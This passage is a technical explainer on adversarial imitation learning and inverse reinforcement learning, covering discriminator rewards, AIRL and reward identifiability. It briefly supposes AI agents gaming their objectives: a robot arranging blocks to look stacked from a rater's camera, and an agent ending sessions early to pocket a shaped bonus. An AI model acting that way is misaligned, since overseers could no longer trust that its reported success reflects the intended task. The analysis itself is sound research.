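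The bias can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The task rewards staying upright, and the robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, which was better than behavioural cloning.

They fix this by letting the discriminator score what happens after an episode ends. They add an *absorbing state*, which the policy enters when an episode finishes and never leaves, to both the policy's episodes and the demonstrations. The discriminator then learns a reward for having finished. In the three-position example, a policy that copies the person now earns 0.69 at every step, before and after reaching the goal. The step back earns nothing, so the detour reduces the total reward by 0.69 before discounting.

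Kostrikov and colleagues tested the fix on demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality by guiding a simulated arm to reach for a block or push it next to another. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, but it learned quickly with the fix. *LS-IQ* (2023) points out that a later imitation method, IQ-Learn, reintroduced the problem by assuming that absorbing states were worth zero, and derives a correction.

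### Demonstrations from people and from machines

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared reward formulas on a much larger scale, with more than 500,000 trained agents and ten control tasks. On five of the tasks, better behaviour made episodes longer. Without an absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards on those five tasks. Adding an absorbing state removed this advantage. The researchers concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitation.

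Eight of the ten tasks used demonstrations from trained agents. With the absorbing state in place, the logit reward did best on all eight. The other two tasks used recordings of people opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, and $-\log(1-D)$ did best on both.

The researchers suspect that the agent could not match the human data exactly on the two human tasks. People decided when they were done, so their recordings varied in length, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. This resembles the mismatch in speed between Christiano's robot and its trainer. Reverse KL, which corresponds to the logit reward, puts no limit on the penalty for a situation that people never reach, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum. The discriminator also worked better on these tasks when it was not given the actions, perhaps because the agent had to make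 similar movements at a different speed.

Two tasks are weak evidence for this explanation, and the human recordings differed from the machine-made ones in other ways. People paused to think, and some hammering attempts had probably failed. Limiting the penalty does not always solve the problem, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has such a limit, also favours the robot that always fails.

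Newer work has not settled the matter. Chirra and colleagues' 2025 search for better reward formulas used demonstrations from trained policies rather than people. So did *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which trained a robot model with 7 billion parameters to imitate a stronger one. With the logit reward, the model's success rate on a simulated pick-and-place task rose from 26.2% to 76.6%. An early version with $-\log(1-D)$ stayed at 25.4%, although its discriminator was right 99.8% of the time. But an early version with the logit reward also stayed at 26.2%, and the first large gain came in a run with a higher policy learning rate. Although the runs differ in too many ways to show which reward is better, they do show that a discriminator can tell two models apart almost perfectly without its reward improving the weaker one at the task.

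### Ways out and what they cost

Christiano responds to the block problem by falling back on maximisation. The robot could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a goal from the person's behaviour and then maximise that outcome, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce what the person intended. A rater who cares about the finished stack would score a slow success above a collapse, so the robot would learn to stack.

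A robot that maximises a rater's score no longer stays close to what a person would do, which was the main attraction of imitation as a safety measure. It looks for whatever scores highest, so if the rater judges from a single camera image, it might arrange the blocks to look like a stack from the camera's position without actually stacking them. Christiano called maximisation a sensible response and the only one that researchers really understood at the time, but he still wanted to repair imitation to avoid such problems.

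In his attempt, described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person must still complete the task but also tries to make the discriminator mistake the result for the machine's. With the blocks, the person would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot could then match a successful demonstration. *Just Imitate Humans?* describes the scheme as no better than ordinary imitation, but it clearly is better in this case.

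The scheme works only if the person and the machine have a method in common. If one can only walk and the other can only crawl, the machine cannot learn to move this way, even though both are able to move. The person also has to understand what the discriminator is picking up on, and Christiano describes the procedure as labour-intensive.

Another fix, from jessicat's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (2016), is to score the imitation only on the aspects that matter. If the discriminator is given the final pile but not the time taken, it can't tell a slow stack from a fast one, so the robot can match the person exactly by succeeding 95% of the time. The risk is that nothing constrains the aspects left out, and jessicat says it is unclear how safe such a system would be. For example, a discriminator given only the pile would not penalise the robot for swinging its arm dangerously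 while stacking.

Adding a verifier, as Damani and colleagues do, does not solve the block problem by itself. A collapse would get no reward because it fails the check, and a slow stack would get none because a perfect discriminator gives it a $D$ of zero. The combination works if the discriminator has no access to the time taken. Damani and colleagues train their discriminator only on policy outputs that pass the check, so a slow stack would then have a $D$ of 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49, while a collapse would still get no reward. The robot would learn to stack slowly every time. But the designers would have to know that success matters and speed does not, which they cannot learn from the person's behaviour alone.

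## Extracting a reusable reward from the discriminator

Once the policy matches people, an ordinary discriminator scores every output 0.5, so a developer who saves it at the end of training can't use it to rank outputs. A small change to the discriminator's formula lets the developer extract a reward function that is still usable after training. Ideally, this function captures what the person was trying to do, so it still works where copying the person would fail, as with Christiano's slower robot.

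### Filling in the policy's own probability

To become perfect, an ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole fraction $\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{policy}}(y)}$. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, pointed out that developers often know part of it already, because they can compute how probable an output is under many kinds of policy. They put that known number into the formula and train only the rest:

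$$D(y)=\frac{\exp f(y)}{\exp f(y)+p_{\text{policy}}(y)}.$$

This equals the perfect discriminator when $\exp f(y)=p_{\text{human}}(y)$, so the best $f(y)$ is $\log p_{\text{human}}(y)$, whatever the policy does. For the question that people answer 60/30/10, $f$ for answer A is $\log 0.6$, or −0.51. If the policy gives A 90% of the time, $D$ for A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 0.40. $D$ rises to 0.50 when the policy matches people, but $f$ stays at −0.51.

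The policy's reward in this scheme is the discriminator's logit, $f(y)-\log p_{\text{policy}}(y)$. A developer can keep $f$ after training. The other term depends on the current policy, and its average is the policy's entropy, so it rewards varied outputs.

Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator amounts to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person produces a sequence of actions $\tau$ with probability $\exp(-c(\tau))/Z$, where $c$ is the cost of the sequence and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Costs are hard to fit because $Z$ is a sum over every possible sequence. Finn and colleagues replaced $\exp f$ with $\exp(-c)/Z$. The value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is then a standard sampling estimate of the sum, and at that value the loss has the same gradient as the likelihood of the demonstrations, so training the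 discriminator also fits a cost function. They contrast this with Ho and Ermon's method, where the cost stays implicit in an unrestricted discriminator and can't be recovered.

The change requires the policy's probability for exactly the output that the discriminator reads. This is easy to compute when a language model writes the text without reasoning first, but much harder when it reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer alone is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it. The same sum hampers supervised fine-tuning.

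### A reward for being common

Suppose a developer freezes $f$ for the three-answer question and trains a new policy on it, with an entropy bonus. The policy that maximises average reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The results depend on how the developer scales the reward:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% |
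| Frozen reward $f$ | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Policy trained on $f$ | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Policy trained on $2f$ | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Policy trained on $f$ with no entropy bonus | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the reward squares the human probabilities, which become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 before rescaling. Halving the entropy bonus would have the same effect. Errors fall from 10% to about 2%, whereas a discriminator that kept training would return them to 10%. A frozen reward can thus produce a policy that makes fewer errors than the people who supplied the data.

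But the policy improves only because the mistake is rare. If 60% of people gave the wrong answer, doubling would raise the error rate to 78%. Doubling can also raise the error rate when most people are right. Suppose 70% of people answer correctly, split evenly among seven correct answers, and the other 30% all make the same mistake. Each correct answer has a probability of 0.10, which squares to 0.01, while the mistake's 0.30 squares to 0.09. The new policy then makes the mistake 56% of the time. Bug fixing could easily be like this, since programmers can repair most faults in many ways, and those who get it wrong may still tend to make the same wrong repair.

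Doubling also favours short, predictable texts, because each added token lowers a text's log-probability. In practice, $f$ is only an estimate, and it is least reliable for outputs that neither people nor the old policy produced. If it overrates such an output, no later discriminator update will correct the score.

The frozen reward's only information about quality is how often the demonstrator makes each choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, notes that a perfectly trained discriminator of this kind identifies the demonstrator's log choice probabilities "and nothing more". Economists have long estimated the same quantity directly from records of choices. For text, a developer could get it without a discriminator by fine-tuning a model on the demonstrations and reading off its log-probabilities.

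### From frequency to value

Finn and colleagues scored whole sequences of actions. When Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this, the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy little to learn from. On a simulated four-legged "ant" it led to a score of 460.6, against 1,238.6 for a version that classifies single steps. That version became adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. In its simplest form the discriminator is

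$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The formula includes the policy's probability of an action in a given state, but not how often the policy reaches that state. A perfect discriminator would use both, so $f$ has to make up the difference:

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\rho_E(s)$ and $\rho_\pi(s)$ measure how often the demonstrator and the learner visit state $s$. The last term makes $f$ depend on the learner until those frequencies match, at which point the term is zero and only $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ remains. Fu and colleagues found that a reward taken from the end of training tends to overfit the latest policy, and that it is hard to train a new policy from scratch on it. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

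The log-probability has a further meaning if the demonstrator is *soft-optimal*, which means choosing better actions more often according to a particular formula. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for an action now plus the discounted value of everything that follows, and let $V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ be the value of the state. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$, so

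$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the *advantage* of the action. If the people in the example are soft-optimal, they value answer A 1.79 more than the mistake. If they don't know the right answer, the same number measures only how common the mistake is, not what they want.

Even with a soft-optimal demonstrator, the advantage makes a poor reward in a new environment, because it depends on both the goal and which actions led to it in the original environment. Fu and colleagues show this with three states, which we can picture as a hall and two rooms. The good room gives a reward of 1, the bad room gives −1, and both lead back to the hall. The left door leads to the good room and the right door to the bad one. A reward of 1 for taking the left door and −1 for taking the right, with none for the rooms, produces the same behaviour. If we then swap the rooms, a policy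 trained on the door reward keeps going left and repeatedly enters the bad room.

### Separating the goal from the route

AIRL's full version splits $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The function $g$ should capture the goal and depends only on the current state. The *shaping term*, $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, should capture the route. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which proves that adding such a term to a reward never changes which policy is best. The terms cancel along the way. The first step adds $\gamma h(s_1)$, the discounted second step subtracts it again, and so on, until only $-h(s_0)$ is left, which the policy can't affect.

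In the example with the rooms, $g$ can assign 1 to the good room and −1 to the bad one, while $h$ accounts for the doors. A developer would then discard $h$ and train a new policy on $g$.

This works only if the data force the split to come out that way. Suppose that the true reward $r$ depends only on the state and that every action has a certain result. The advantage is then $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, and perfect training makes $f$ equal to it. Let $u(s)=h(s)-V(s)$ be the error in $h$. Rearranging gives

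$$g(s)-r(s)=u(s)-\gamma u(s').$$

The left side doesn't depend on the next state, so $u$ must be equal for all states that can directly follow $s$. If $u$ is equal across all states, $g$ differs from the true reward only by a constant. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the best behaviour, provided the policy can't change the length of episodes.

Fu and colleagues' *decomposability condition* ensures that $u$ is constant. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

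Two rewards can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square horizontally or vertically every turn, so that it alternates between white and black squares. If we add a bonus $c$ to every white square and subtract $c/\gamma$ from every black one, the two cancel over each pair of moves after discounting, so the piece's behaviour can't reveal whether the bonus exists. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes this ambiguity for any environment that cycles in this way. If a new rule then lets the piece stand still, a policy trained on the altered reward may stay on a white square to collect the bonus. If the original rules had allowed this, the piece would not have had to alternate between colours, and the ambiguity would not have arisen.

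According to Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, any state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour also gives the right behaviour under all other dynamics, provided the true reward depends only on the state and the decomposability condition holds. Conversely, by Theorem 5.2, a reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must be state-only. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a goal about how to do something, such as moving the arm gently, unless the state includes that information.

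### Tests in changed environments

Fu and colleagues tested the split on small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the agent earned a reward only for acting from one particular state. With a state-only $g$, AIRL recovered the true reward. When $g$ could also depend on the action, it recovered something close to the advantage. They then changed the transitions and trained new policies on each learned reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other did only slightly better than random.

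The next test used a maze in which the path around a wall was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. New policies trained on rewards that depended on actions followed the old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test changed the body. AIRL learned a reward from demonstrations of the ant running forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its legs. This ant is in much the same position as the block-stacking robot, since it can't reproduce what the demonstrator did. These are the average scores over five runs:

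| Training for the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Imitation policy from the healthy ant, reused unchanged | −58.8 |

With the recovered reward, the ant learned to turn forwards and crawl on its two working legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. The reused imitation policy didn't move forwards at all. This is good evidence that a recovered reward can work on a changed body even when a copied policy fails. Still, the new policy got only about 40% of the score achievable with the true reward.

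The conditions were also favourable. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning on a reward the experimenters had written. A true reward therefore existed, and the demonstrators pursued it consistently. In the maze and ant tests, $g$ could only be a linear function of the state, which suits a goal as simple as running forwards.

When nothing changes between training and use, AIRL's extra structure brings no clear benefit. With 50 demonstrations per task, AIRL scored 1,238.6 on the healthy ant, and Ho and Ermon's method scored 1,358.7. On a simulated running "half-cheetah", AIRL scored 1,839.8 and their method 1,642.8. Fu and colleagues consider the overall difference negligible. These AIRL scores come from the version whose reward could depend on actions. The state-only version, the one whose rewards transfer, scored only 891.9 on the half-cheetah.

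### Corrections to the theory

Theorem 5.1 is too strong as stated. Its proof fails when actions have random results, because behaviour then constrains only the average of $u$ over the possible next states, not its value at each one. Cao and colleagues gave a counterexample with only one action. In a two-state version, that action leads to either state with probability one half. The states are linked, so the decomposability condition holds. But an agent with one action behaves the same way whatever its reward, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

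*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states AIRL's reward-recovery result only for deterministic environments. It adds that the result requires training to reach a global optimum, which AIRL can't guarantee.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different condition. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities that the demonstrator moves from each state to each other state, and let $|S|$ be the number of states. Their condition is

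$$\mathrm{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1.$$

This means only a constant function of the state keeps the same expected value from one step to the next, wherever the demonstrator starts. They argue that AIRL can then recover a transferable reward.

The rank condition does not repair the theorem, because the two-state counterexample also satisfies it. In that example, $P-I$ has the required rank of 1, but the reward is still completely undetermined. The proof solves the equations with the error in the recovered reward set to zero, which is nearly what it needs to prove.

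The condition isn't necessary either. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example that fails it. The two outer states lead only to themselves, and the middle one leads to each of the three with probability one third. Suppose the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the demonstrator chooses among them equally often. All three states are then linked, the environment is deterministic, and Fu and colleagues' argument recovers the reward up to a constant. If the middle state instead has a single action with a random destination, the reward is undetermined. Because the matrix $P$ averages over actions, it is the same in both environments, so no test of $P$ alone can distinguish them.

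*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a second paper with the same lead author, argues that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. It draws the transition probabilities at random, so that every state can lead directly to every other, and proves that the condition then holds with high probability as the number of states grows. The proof also allows for a limited number of blocked transitions, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with it. But this is little reassurance if the condition doesn't guarantee that the reward can be recovered. The assumption that nearly every state can lead directly to every other is also unrealistic for most tasks, since a robot in a maze can't jump from any position to any other.

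Their experiments are more informative. They learned rewards with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses only data from the current policy. They then trained new policies on those rewards with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data and includes an entropy bonus. In three maze transfers and two changes to the ant's body, this combination performed almost as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. The earlier paper attributes this to the entropy bonus getting mixed into the reward, while the later one attributes it to noise from reusing old data. The choice of learning algorithm can determine whether a recovered reward is useful, and none of the theorems about linked states take that choice into account.

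Kang's combined requirements are that the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, the demonstrator covers a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these fails, the data may no longer determine how $f$ divides into goal and route.

### Applying the condition to text

Text generation meets some of these requirements better than robotics does. The environment is deterministic, and making the reward depend only on the state is no real restriction, because the state is the text so far, which includes every earlier action.

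However, text does not meet the decomposability condition, which requires a chain of links between any two states. Two states are linked if one state can lead to both in a single step. "The cat" and "The dog" are linked because both can follow "The". But each prefix can be reached only from the prefix one token shorter, so "The cat sat" is linked only to other continuations of "The cat", and no chain connects it to "The dog sat". AIRL's guarantee therefore does not apply to texts of more than one token.

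This leaves one free number for every unfinished prefix. For example, with no discounting, we can raise the reward of "The cat" by 1 and lower the reward of each of its one-token continuations by 1. Every finished text that starts with "The cat" passes through exactly one of those continuations, so its total reward stays the same. A soft-optimal writer would therefore behave the same under both versions of the reward, and we couldn't tell which is right from any amount of human text.

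The argument treats each finished text as a separate state. A developer could instead make all texts lead to one shared end state. Any prefix at which a writer can stop would then lead both to that end state and to the prefix's continuations, which would link the continuations of all such prefixes. But a state-only reward could not distinguish the end of a good text from the end of a bad one, so it would have to reward good prefixes whenever a text passed through them. For example, a text that went on to say "The answer is 42" would still be rewarded for passing through "The answer is 4".

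The ambiguity has a limited effect on ordinary text generation. It doesn't change the total reward for a finished text, so the recovered reward still ranks whole answers to the same prompt by how often people write them. The main reason for splitting $f$ was to protect the reward against changes in dynamics, and the rules for adding tokens are the same in training and use. The ambiguity matters more if a developer uses $g$ to score unfinished work, such as the first steps of a proof.

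It also matters for agents that run commands or use websites. If an agent's state is its full history, every history again has only one parent, but here the dynamics can change. Suppose programmers always run the tests before submitting a fix. One reward gives 1 for a working submission. Another adds a bonus for having just run the tests and subtracts the same amount at the next step, whatever it is. Both fit the programmers' behaviour equally well. If a new time limit can end the session straight after the tests, an agent trained on the second reward may aim to finish there to get the bonus without the deduction.

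## How many goals fit the same human behaviour

AIRL recovers the right reward only under narrow conditions. To see how much of this is due to the algorithm and how much to the data, suppose an observer already knows how the environment works and exactly how likely a person is to take each action in each situation.

What we can infer about a person's goals from their behaviour depends on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how choices follow from goals, such as soft-optimality. Many rewards fit the same behaviour even if the model is exactly right. More fit if the model is slightly wrong, and almost any reward fits if the observer has to infer the model from the same behaviour.

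### Two reasons to stop at a café

Suppose a person can walk straight from home to work or stop at a café on the way. There are three states and only one choice, which the person makes at home. The discount factor is 0.9, and nothing counts after the person arrives at work. Here are two possible rewards:

| Move | Enjoys the café | Dislikes the café |
|---|---|---|
| Home to work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Home to café | 1 | −8 |
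| Café to work | 0 | 10 |

The second person hates the café but loves arriving at work with a coffee. The café route is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the first person and −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 to the second. Walking straight to work is worth 0.5 to both, so if they are soft-optimal, both stop at the café 62% of the time.

The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, the general form of AIRL's shaping term. It takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and changes a reward $R_1$ into

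$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is −10 for the café and 0 elsewhere. Entering the café therefore earns 9 less than before, and leaving it earns 10 more.

Cao and colleagues proved that the ambiguity is as large as the set of possible value functions. A value function $v$ gives the total that the person can expect from each state onwards, including the entropy bonus. The observer can choose any $v$ at all, and exactly one reward will then make the observed policy $\pi$ soft-optimal with those values:

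$$f(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ from $s$ with action $a$, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. In the example, the value of being at home is 1.47 for both people, so the reward for going to the café is −0.47 + 1.47 − 0.9 × $v(\text{café})$. This reward is 1 if the café's value is 0, and −8 if the café's value is 10. Any other value for the café would fit the behaviour equally well.

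Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ of the reward's numbers undetermined, one for each state.

This ambiguity does no harm if the environment stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that if a person is soft-optimal, all the rewards that fit their behaviour rank every policy in that environment in the same order. The same holds for *Boltzmann-rational* people, who choose noisily but rate each action as if all their later choices will be perfect. If people always choose optimally, the rewards that fit agree on the best policies but can disagree about the rest, because an observer who sees only perfect choices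 can't tell minor mistakes from disastrous ones.

### Watching one goal under different conditions

The two café-goers would behave differently from each other if they were less patient. With a discount factor of 0.8, the café route is still worth 1 to the first person but −8 + 0.8 × 10 = 0 to the second. The first still stops at the café 62% of the time, while the second now stops only 38% of the time.

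Cao and colleagues generalised this. Suppose two soft-optimal people have the same reward but different discount factors, or live in environments with different transition probabilities. If the environments differ enough, the behaviour of both people together determines the reward up to an added constant. "Enough" has an exact meaning. Consider changes $w$ and $\tilde w$ to the two people's values that would alter the inferred reward in the same way:

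$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

The pair of environments is *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces at least one of the changes to be the same for every state.

That condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Two people's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when

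$$\mathrm{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The unknowns are the two people's values for each state, $2|S|$ numbers in total. Each state-action pair gives one equation, because both people receive the same reward for it. The rank condition ensures that these equations leave only one number free, the added constant. A third person adds $|S|$ unknowns and another block of equations, and the required rank becomes $3|S|-1$.

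When only the discount factor differs, the condition is equivalent to the one for recovering a state-only reward from a single person. The café example doesn't meet this condition. Comparing the two discount factors shows how much the person values being at the café, but not whether there is a bonus for leaving home, since both routes would earn it. Text doesn't meet the condition either. For example, comparing patient and impatient writers could not reveal a bonus for writing the first token, because every text has a first token.

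Rolland and colleagues also proved that in some environments, no number of people is enough to identify their goal. This happens whenever the state includes an *exogenous variable*, one that changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather. Someone's behaviour can show that they prefer the café when it rains, but not whether they like rain, because they can't affect how much of it they get. For a language model, the user's question is exogenous because nothing the model writes changes it. We therefore can't tell from human answers whether people would rather face one question than another, which would matter for an agent that chooses its own tasks.

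One remedy is to consider only rewards that are weighted sums of a few chosen features, such as minutes of walking and cups of coffee. This leaves fewer unknowns, but it depends on the features including everything the person cares about. Rolland and colleagues give the corresponding rank condition. They also give a condition under which any reward that fits two people will produce optimal behaviour in a third environment. This second condition can hold even if the reward remains ambiguous.

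Small measurement errors can undo these guarantees. In the café example, the café's value equals the difference between the two people's log-odds of stopping there, divided by the difference between their discount factors. If the observer records 63% instead of 62% for one person, the estimate moves by about 0.4 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, and by about 4 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. The theorem also assumes that both people have the same goal and that the observer knows how patient each is. Watching one person in two situations is probably more realistic than finding two people with identical goals.

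### Using the reward under new rules

More often, a developer has data from one environment and wants to use the recovered reward in another. Skalse and Abate illustrate the danger with a grid whose edges wrap around. During the demonstrations, the grid is slippery. Someone who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three directions work in the same way. Later, the grid is dry and every move goes exactly where the person intends. Here is a pair of rewards for which this matters:

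| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward B. The averages for the other directions also match, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour there. But on the dry grid, a person with reward A goes right and a person with reward B goes left.

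Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, ignoring differences in scale and any others that can't affect how the rewards rank policies in the new environment. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in exactly the opposite order, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Whatever behaviour the observer saw, some pairs of rewards that fit it are at a distance of 1 in the new environment, or arbitrarily close to 1, so a recovered reward can be as wrong as possible by this measure.

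The result applies to soft-optimal, Boltzmann-rational and perfectly optimal people. It holds if the transition probabilities differ even slightly in at least one state. It also holds if the discount factors differ at all, provided that actions affect what happens next in at least one state.

These theorems cover worst cases. They prove that badly wrong rewards fit the data, but don't estimate how often an algorithm would choose one. To go badly wrong after a small change, such a reward must also contain large amounts that cancelled out before the change. Suppose the café-goer's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89. A reward that fits the old behaviour will now favour walking straight to work only if it gives more than 50 for leaving the café, which is 100 times the difference that decides the person's route. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to select it. Skalse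 and Abate note that the same framework can give guarantees that hold with high probability if the true reward probably belongs to a restricted set, such as simple rewards, and the algorithm searches only that set.

The theorems also allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the outcome. AIRL's assumption of a state-only reward rules out both A and B, which depend on the direction of movement. Cao and colleagues' theorem about two environments assumes that an action in a given state earns the same reward in both. Reward B violates this, since trying to go right earns an average of 1 on the slippery grid and −1 on the dry one.

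### A wrong model of the person

So far, the observer has had the correct behavioural model. Now suppose a person who can have tea or coffee picks tea nine times in ten. In a choice with no later consequences, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational people behave alike. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option, then

$$P(\text{tea})=\frac{e^{\beta r(\text{tea})}}{e^{\beta r(\text{tea})}+e^{\beta r(\text{coffee})}}.$$

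With $\beta=1$, tea must be worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, more than coffee. If the person chooses more noisily, with $\beta=\tfrac12$, tea must be worth about 4.39 more. An observer who assumes the wrong noise level gets the size of the preference wrong but still concludes that the person prefers tea.

According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong noise level is the only error the two noisy models can have if the recovered reward must rank all policies correctly. The noise level can even vary with the person's goal.

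The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many more errors about how the person behaves if only the best policies have to be right. The person only has to be most likely to take the best action in each state and sometimes take each of the others. For example, a person might pick their favourite drink most often and choose among the others out of habit. The observer would misjudge how much they like the other drinks but would still identify their favourite. The model of a perfectly optimal person tolerates no errors, even by this weaker standard.

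With either noisy model, if the discount factor or the description of the environment is wrong, however slightly, the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one, on a scale where 1 means opposite. This matters in practice because behavioural research suggests that people don't have one fixed discount factor. *Hyperbolic discounting*, where each extra day of delay matters less the further away it is, fits human choices better.

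Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. Someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time prefers tea under the noisy model, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time prefers coffee. The observer can easily confuse the two and infer the opposite of the true preference. Little is at stake here because both people are nearly indifferent, but the distance measure ignores the size of a preference and treats the two rewards as complete opposites. Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without affecting behaviour.

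Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but making the models more accurate reduces those errors. An approximately correct model is therefore still useful, although it doesn't guarantee an accurate reward in general.

### Tea lovers and mistaken coffee lovers

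An observer could try to avoid assuming a behavioural model by inferring it from the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. For the tea drinker, at least four combinations fit:

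| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea, by $\ln 9$ | Picks better options more often |
| Coffee, by $\ln 9$ | Picks worse options more often, by the same formula with a minus sign |
| Nothing in particular | Picks tea nine times in ten out of habit |
| Tea on nine days and coffee on the tenth | Always picks what they want that day |

Any reward can explain any behaviour in this way, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. More data can't separate the tea lover from the coffee lover in the first two rows, since any sequence of choices is as likely from one as from the other. Different environments don't help either if the second planner is always the exact reverse of the first. Asking the person wouldn't settle it, because answering is also an action, and a coffee lover who always acts against their own goals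 might answer "tea".

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A planner and a reward together generate the behaviour, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The habit explanation comes close to this minimum because it needs only the program for the behaviour, an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward of zero.

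Reversing an explanation also takes very little code, just one minus sign on the reward and another on the planner, which cancel out. The coffee explanation is therefore about as simple as the tea explanation. The same applies to the programmers whose bug fixes fail one time in twenty. They may want working programs and occasionally slip, or they may want broken programs and fail to produce them nineteen times in twenty.

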